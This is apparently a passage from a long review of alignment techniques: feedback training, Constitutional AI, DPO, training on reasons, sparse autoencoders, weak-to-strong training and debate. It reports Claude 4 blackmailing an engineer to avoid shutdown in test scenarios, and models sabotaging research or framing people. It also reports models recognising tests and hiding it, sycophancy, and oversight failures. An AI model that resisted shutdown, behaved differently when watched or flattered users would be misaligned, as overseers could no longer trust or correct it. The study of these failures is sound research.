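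Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some ordinary tasks: answering questions about a passage, picking a sensible ending for a text and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this alignment tax by mixing in ordinary web text during the last step, so that the model also earned credit for predicting that text:

$$R(x,y) + \gamma \log \pi(\text{web text})$$

With the right $\gamma$, InstructGPT recovered most of the loss and passed GPT-3 on the test of choosing sensible endings, though it still trailed on translation and two reading tests. Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its earlier version worked less well. The team thought the fix mattered beyond this model because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

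Two other groups soon tested OpenAI's finished models, but neither repeated the training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the largest InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 at removing offensive words from sentences (35.6% correct against 38.5%, a gap small enough to be luck). *Instruction Induction* (2022) gave the models a few examples of a task and had them write the instruction. The largest InstructGPT reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, far ahead of GPT-3, but the smaller ones had no clear advantage over GPT-3 models of the same size. Anthropic trained its own assistant on human comparisons and found that it followed instructions much better, although its staff included people who had developed the method at OpenAI, such as Dario Amodei.

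By August 2026, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) had described training on human feedback as the canonical alignment technique for generative models.

### Written principles

Anthropic's first assistant learned to dodge difficult subjects with stock replies because the people comparing its answers rewarded this. Its training goals were also hard to inspect, since nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out their combined effect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to solve both problems by replacing the human labels for harmlessness with a list of 16 principles.

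The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative prompt, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then have it criticise and rewrite its answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle, and a fresh model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices replace the human comparisons for harmlessness, and the rest of the stage is ordinary feedback training. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons made by AI for harmlessness and 135,296 made by people for helpfulness.

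People then talked to the 52-billion-parameter models and compared their answers. They found the new models less harmful than the ones trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. The new models were also almost never evasive.

The baseline's human labels, however, came from a period when Anthropic had asked workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which was often the evasive one. The people judging the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. Bai and colleagues say this difference probably lowered the baseline's score. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the new instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

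In further experiments, the number of principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness score. Larger models did about as well when they rewrote answers without criticising them first. Some of the most distinctive parts of the recipe may therefore not have contributed much, like pretraining in speech recognition. Too much training led to preachy answers, with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provocative prompts.

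Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution. In its mid-2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was its first to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey certain hard limits even if it considers them unethical. OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec, since May 2024. A company can publish rules without training on them with AI feedback, and publishing them does not ensure that models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec discourages. OpenAI's explanation mentioned changes meant to make better use of user feedback.

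### Preference training without the reward model

Feedback training is awkward to run. The developer may have to keep four networks going at once (the model in training, a copy of its earlier self, the reward model and another that helps with the learning) and generate new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this. Their method, known as DPO, starts from a known solution to the reinforcement learning problem. The model that earns the highest possible reward, after the penalty for drifting, is

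$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It is the earlier model with good answers made more likely and bad ones less likely. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer, so nobody can use the formula directly. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

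The prediction of which answer people will prefer depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the model can learn from that comparison directly, by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

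where $g(y)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start, the model is identical to its earlier self, so the bracket is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. Then $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The developer needs only the model, a copy of its earlier self and a file of comparisons.

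The measured gain from direct preference optimization (DPO) was small. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary feedback training. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses, about 2.7 standard errors from an even split if the responses were independent. The largest model had about 6 billion weights. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no good baseline, because the feedback-trained model they borrowed did no better than the model it started from. But they had hardly tuned DPO, so the comparison probably lacked the usual bias toward a new method.

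*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) describes a weakness in DPO using a toy problem with three possible answers. The earlier model never gives the third answer, and the comparisons cover only the first two. DPO's loss depends only on how the first two answers compare, so a model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can still minimize it. Ordinary feedback training, which usually uses PPO for its reinforcement learning step, rules this out by penalizing drift from the earlier model.

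This did not stop DPO from spreading. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it is much easier to implement and tune than feedback training with a reward model, and has become a standard alternative for open-weight models. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of modern recipes. Developers of quite different models use it:

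- *Limite 1B* (2026) reports one pass of DPO, adjusted for the length of the answers, in a small model.
- *Thomson* (2026) uses two rounds of DPO in place of a separate imitation stage, which had quickly damaged the model's general abilities.
- *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) finds that reports on ten leading image generators, published between April 2025 and April 2026, have settled on DPO combined with reinforcement learning.

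Many of these uses have little to do with alignment. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, used DPO to improve an open model's reasoning. The model had stopped improving by imitating good answers from a stronger model, and further imitation made it worse. The developers instead paired those answers with worse ones and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

DPO also seems to have made one alignment problem worse in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the version with 7 billion weights wrongly agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it. The rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Half of the DPO data paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one. Training on that half alone led to more sycophancy than training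 on the other half, for which a GPT model had judged the answers. DPO teaches a model whatever separates the preferred answers from the others, including differences the developers may not have intended to teach.

### Training on reasons

Feedback training works in the kinds of situations its data covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. That had been enough for a chatbot, but when researchers put Claude 4 in fictional scenarios as an agent with access to company email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

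Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
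| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows end in the same good behaviour, but those in the third explain it better. The team produced them by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to think about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The 3% is the result for the best of several sets of instructions, so it is probably a little too low, but a fall from 15% to 3% is too large for that to explain. The advice data worked best for its size, although in it the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Most of the effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%.

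A model could score low on these scenarios just by learning to recognise them, so the team also ran automated audits that cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

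The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which matters because a technique is useless to a developer if its effect wears off during the rest of training.

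Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow, and warn that results may depend on details of Anthropic's training. They call for other laboratories to repeat the work, but there is little public sign yet that any has. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between passing a test and behaving well in general. Days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it updated the model's system card to identify which alignment tests it had built after training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

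### The dispute over feedback training

Some alignment researchers think that feedback training was a bad use of their field's time. In their view it won because it made products better, and it left the harder problems alone, such as a model that behaves well only while people can check it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work two months after the release of ChatGPT. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

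Christiano agrees that the method does not solve those problems, and that progress on it is not automatically progress on alignment. He argues that researchers had to build the basic version first. The simplest plausible plans for alignment involve people judging a model's actions and training it on their judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong with it later. More ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same techniques. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good answers "works nearly as well", and that others would soon have developed feedback training anyway. His wild guess was that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

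A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that training on human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter also argued that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its free chat interface and to a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. They came closer to agreement after the commenter put total AI investment for the year at $200 billion to $500 billion and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to it. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

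They still disagreed about whether imitation would have worked as well. The commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users in early 2023, but relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. InstructGPT provides better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers, and people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This large gap favours the critics on the commercial question, although contractors' preferences are not the same as what customers will pay for.

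Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed feedback training anyway, the alignment researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing useful work sooner has value, and that any harm has to be weighed against it. This is a fair reply, but nobody has a good way to measure either the value or the harm.

Critics also worry about what RLHF does to a model. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt.

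Later events support both sides. Claude 4's blackmail shows that years of feedback training on chats did not prepare a model to act on its own. But the methods that reduced the blackmail came from the same line of work. Anthropic used a model that already followed instructions to write the advice data, and tested the constitution documents by continuing training with reinforcement learning. This partly supports Christiano's claim that the basic version makes work on harder problems easier. It is still unclear whether the approach can handle a model that deliberately hides its behaviour, because the scenarios and audits catch only what a model does while researchers are watching.

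### Evidence and commercial value

Four of the features that make a result persuasive apply fairly naturally to these techniques. The last column adds what the developer gains apart from better alignment:

| Technique | Strong baseline | Further tasks | Outside repetition | Fits existing systems | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | yes | yes | part | part | large: models do what customers ask |
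| Constitutional AI | part | part | unclear | yes | some: fewer labels to buy, fewer evasive answers |
| DPO | part | yes | yes | yes | large: simpler training |
| Training on reasons | part | yes | no | yes | some: agents that businesses can trust |

Human feedback best matches the pattern from speech recognition. Its gains held across robots, summaries and customers' requests, against baselines that OpenAI had tried to make strong. InstructGPT was also tested on real customers' prompts, much as speech companies tested systems on their own recordings. But the most notable result was that people preferred its more useful answers. Improvements in toxicity were small and depended on the prompt, and bias did not improve. The method would probably not have spread so far if InstructGPT had been just as truthful and polite but no more useful than the baseline.

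DPO's lead over ordinary feedback training was about the size of many gains that did not change their fields. It spread because it removed the reward model and a difficult training loop, and its results were at least as good in its first tests. In speech recognition, a network that matched the Gaussian system but took more computation was not worth adopting. DPO took less computation than the method it was compared with, and a developer who already had a file of comparisons could try it with little effort.

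The features explain the adoption of the other two techniques less well, because Anthropic adopted both without waiting for anyone else to replicate the results. It had invented them, could test them on its own models and did not have to persuade another company. Independent replication matters more for whether other developers adopt a technique, and there is much less public evidence that they have adopted these two than human feedback and DPO. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to adopt them, since few customers would buy an agent that might blackmail their staff.

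## Why have other promising alignment results not spread?

Human feedback spread because it made products better, and DPO because it made training simpler. Sparse autoencoders, weak-to-strong training and debate also began with promising results, but none has become a standard part of aligning a model. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in most comparisons. Weak-to-strong training did very well on small models and then seems to have failed on a real one. Debate has helped judges in experiments, mainly when the judge could not see the evidence.

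### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. To find out what the numbers mean, a researcher could check what makes each neuron active. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series of papers, describes toy models that researchers built to study how this happens. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

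A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the activations $x$, turns them into a much longer list $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The original kind of SAE learns its weights by minimising

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises having many active entries in $f$. The SAE might therefore describe 4,000 activations with 50 active entries out of 100,000. Each entry is called a feature. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and then label it, for example as "legal language".

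In October 2023, Anthropic researchers applied this to a tiny one-layer language model and had a person rate how interpretable the results were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. In May 2024, the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Scaling SAEs to larger models became one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

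Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that SAEs rebuilt activations badly. If a researcher replaced one layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Most papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the point seemed true, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Nobody had a good way to find out, because there is no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against.

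### What happened against simple baselines

One use for SAEs is steering, which means changing a model's activations to push it towards some concept. *AxBench* (2025) tested this by having models follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($q$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

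$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/q}$$

An answer that scores 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall, so a model that talks about bridges but ignores the question gets no credit. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, with SAEs well behind.

SAEs can also be used for detection, which is usually done with a linear probe. The probe learns from labelled examples how to weight a model's activations so that their sum indicates whether something is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that some earlier encouraging results for SAEs on practical tasks each studied a single example, with baselines that varied in rigour. The same researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, and wrote afterwards in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "were initially tricked by promising results". Each time they looked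 hard for a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task where they expected SAEs to do better, which was detecting prompts with harmful intent, including those disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They reasoned that a classifier built on a few readable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty sentence in capitals.

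| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | nearly perfect, even on the new prompts |
| One SAE feature | failed to fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | fitted the training prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones |
| SAE features after extra training on chats | closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | significantly worse than the first probe on the new prompts |

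The last row suggests that the SAE discarded information the task needed. The SAEs did help expose accidental differences between the data sets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Fixing these may have helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

The team did not think this result was enough by itself to change direction. They were persuaded because other groups had got similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and because the few clear wins for SAEs were mostly on contrived tasks. If SAEs were a big step forward, they wrote, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines. They made SAE research a lower priority but expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

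In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also criticized how the team had measured progress. During 2024 its benchmark had been how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. Scores improved, but nobody could say how much improvement was needed, or for what. The team learned much more from tasks with a practical goal, which it calls proxy tasks. Like the speech researchers, the SAE researchers had a score for comparing methods and improved it, but users of speech recognition already wanted a lower word error rate.

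The same post describes a case from Anthropic that tested the alternatives on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers took two contrasting prompts, $A$ and $B$, and used the difference in the model's activations $h$ as a direction for "this is a test". They then subtracted that direction while the model worked:

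$$v = h(A) - h(B), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better, even though researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions than a single pair of prompts could.

### Were the tests fair to SAEs?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on the same benchmark. This suggests that SAEs did poorly before partly because of the wrong choice of features. *Steering LLMs?* also presents evidence that SAEs may not need to be very sparse to steer well. But the main attraction of SAEs was that they find concepts without labels, and a developer who has labels can fine-tune the model directly.

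A more radical objection is that SAEs solve a problem that modern networks mostly don't have. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that counted each neuron's two directions of activation separately. Roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2% to 4%. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, the most generous measure had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and changes in network design.

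Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that people or programs can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If this holds up, the strong baseline that SAE research lacked for years was the network's own neurons. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also works for a company with an interest in the answer. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it.

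### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic still used SAEs in 2026, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as a valuable tool. But in December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable parts. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have done things that needed investigating, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

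Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented example, an autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a list of features.

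The training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so a good rebuilding score does not prove that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool beat the baselines.

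The new tools are also easier to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and similar methods have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". The new tools produce sentences, which a safety team can read without learning to interpret a list of features. According to Lindsey, such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

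### Weak-to-strong training

People can now check much of what models do. If models become much better than people at some task, their supervisors will make mistakes in judging their work, and a model trained on those judgements might learn the mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a larger model on those labels and measured how much better it did than the small model.

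The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, then the score is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would score 0.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model taught by a model about the size of GPT-2 recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% with plain training. That task is the closest to what developers would need, since reward models predict the same preferences in training on human feedback.

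Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and reached a score of 0.23 on a chat data set. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, this cost about $18,000.

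There are reasons for caution about the agents' result, although closing nearly the whole gap to the best possible system would have been sensational in speech recognition. The agents worked far more hours than the two people, and they could submit attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Nobody will have those answers when models are doing work that people can't check. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain also vanished in production.

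One such failure is not enough to identify the cause. The winning method may have suited those two small models, that data set, or a quirk of the score. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes another way the approach can fail, which an average score can hide. A strong student can be confidently wrong on exactly the examples its teacher is bad at. The paper compares four training methods on two safety data sets and suggests tracking how much the strong model's confidence varies as an early warning.

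The same weak-to-strong training recipe does not work on other models and tasks. There is also little immediate demand for it, because developers can still pay people who are better judges than a tiny model. Agents have had more lasting success on alignment failures with public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose those failures partly because fixes can be checked with an objective test instead of a fallible person's judgment.

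### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy even if the judge knows much less than the debaters.

Suppose a model's answer rests on a calculation with 1,000 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. An opposing debater says the result is wrong, and both debaters state what they think the value was halfway through. If they disagree there, the mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After ten rounds of halving, one disputed step is left, which the judge can check. Irving and his colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that, in theory and with perfect debaters, a judge can settle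 far harder questions through debate than by checking a single argument.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, a program that could see only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% with debate. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. These are large gains, but they come from a game with ten possible answers and no language.

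Results with people and real text have been more mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a single argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate at greater length about stories the judge could not read. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, tried to persuade them.

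In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges got 88% of the answers right with debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges got 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the benefit may grow as models improve.

However, the judges in that experiment could not see the text, so their accuracy without help was close to guessing. The text was hidden deliberately, to stand in for knowledge that a future model has and a person lacks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks the same year, with language models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text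 that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic. Stronger debaters again helped the judges, though less than in the earlier study.

In theory, a dishonest debater might also build an argument with so many parts that neither side can find the false one, and the halving trick would then fail. Irving and two colleagues proposed a version of debate in 2025 that avoids this under certain assumptions, but their proof is about ideal debaters and isn't evidence about language models.

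Irving, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-authored *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper names two leading candidates for training agents on tasks that people find hard to judge: scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, and generalisation, the effect that weak-to-strong experiments measure. According to the paper, both are likely to run into new problems if AI agents do the alignment research. For example, training pushes an agent's mistakes towards the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same weights and data are likely to make related mistakes. That could matter a lot for debate, since an opponent that shares a mistake will not point it out.

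Debate is not part of any widely used recipe for aligning commercial models. It needs several model calls and a judge for each example, while preference training with one reward model is simpler and works well enough on tasks that people can check. So debate offers no clear gain on ordinary tasks, and there is little demand for it.

### Failed tests and missing tests

"It did not spread" covers quite different situations:

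| Technique and use | Tests so far | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, to detect or steer towards a known concept | several groups, strong baselines: mostly lost | a gain over a strong baseline |
| SAEs, to discover unexpected things | useful case by case, few direct comparisons | a clear comparison with simpler tools |
| Weak-to-strong training | large gain on small models, lost in production | transfer |
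| Debate | gains when the judge lacks the evidence, mixed otherwise | transfer and demand |

Only the first row describes a technique that failed a reasonably fair test, and researchers dispute the result for steering. Weak-to-strong training failed a realistic test, but one method's failure is weak evidence about the whole approach. Debate has not had a realistic test, in which a developer trains a product with it and compares the result with ordinary feedback training.

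As supporters of all three can point out, neural networks also looked weak in speech recognition for most of the 1990s. Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell a technique's fundamental flaws from its fixable ones, and mention that a fairly small change to how SAEs learn had recently reduced one known fault substantially. But supporters of nearly every failed method could have made the same argument, so it can justify pursuing a technique but not accepting it.

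One way to test whether a technique is held back by something it lacks is to supply that thing and see whether the gain grows, as it did for neural networks in speech recognition. SAEs have had plenty of computing power and attention, and researchers scaled them to the largest models without finding a clear advantage. Supplying labels did help, but SAEs were attractive because they didn't need labels.

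Another test is whether the technique makes different mistakes from its rivals, as the deep network for speech did. For SAEs, the closest experiment is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which combined SAE probes with ordinary ones. If the SAE probes had picked up information that the others missed, the combination should have done better, but it gave no consistent improvement. This is stronger evidence against SAEs as detectors than losing to the baseline is. It is not evidence about using SAEs for discovery, where the researcher does not yet know what to detect.

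The most informative experiment for weak-to-strong training would fix one recipe in advance and run it unchanged on several larger models and on new tasks, much as Microsoft applied its voice search recipe to telephone calls. If the share of the gap recovered stayed high as the student model got larger, the failure in production would look like a problem with one method. If each new model needed its own tuning against the correct answers, the technique would be of little use in the situation it was designed for.

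Debate needs a harder baseline. Experiments should compare a judge who reads a debate with a judge who gets another form of help that uses the same amount of computation, such as a single model's list of the weak points in each answer. The task should be one where developers already struggle to check the work, such as reviewing a long change to a program, and where the correct answer becomes known later. If the debate judge's lead grew as the debaters got stronger and the judge stayed the same, that would be a better reason to invest in debate than any of its results so far.
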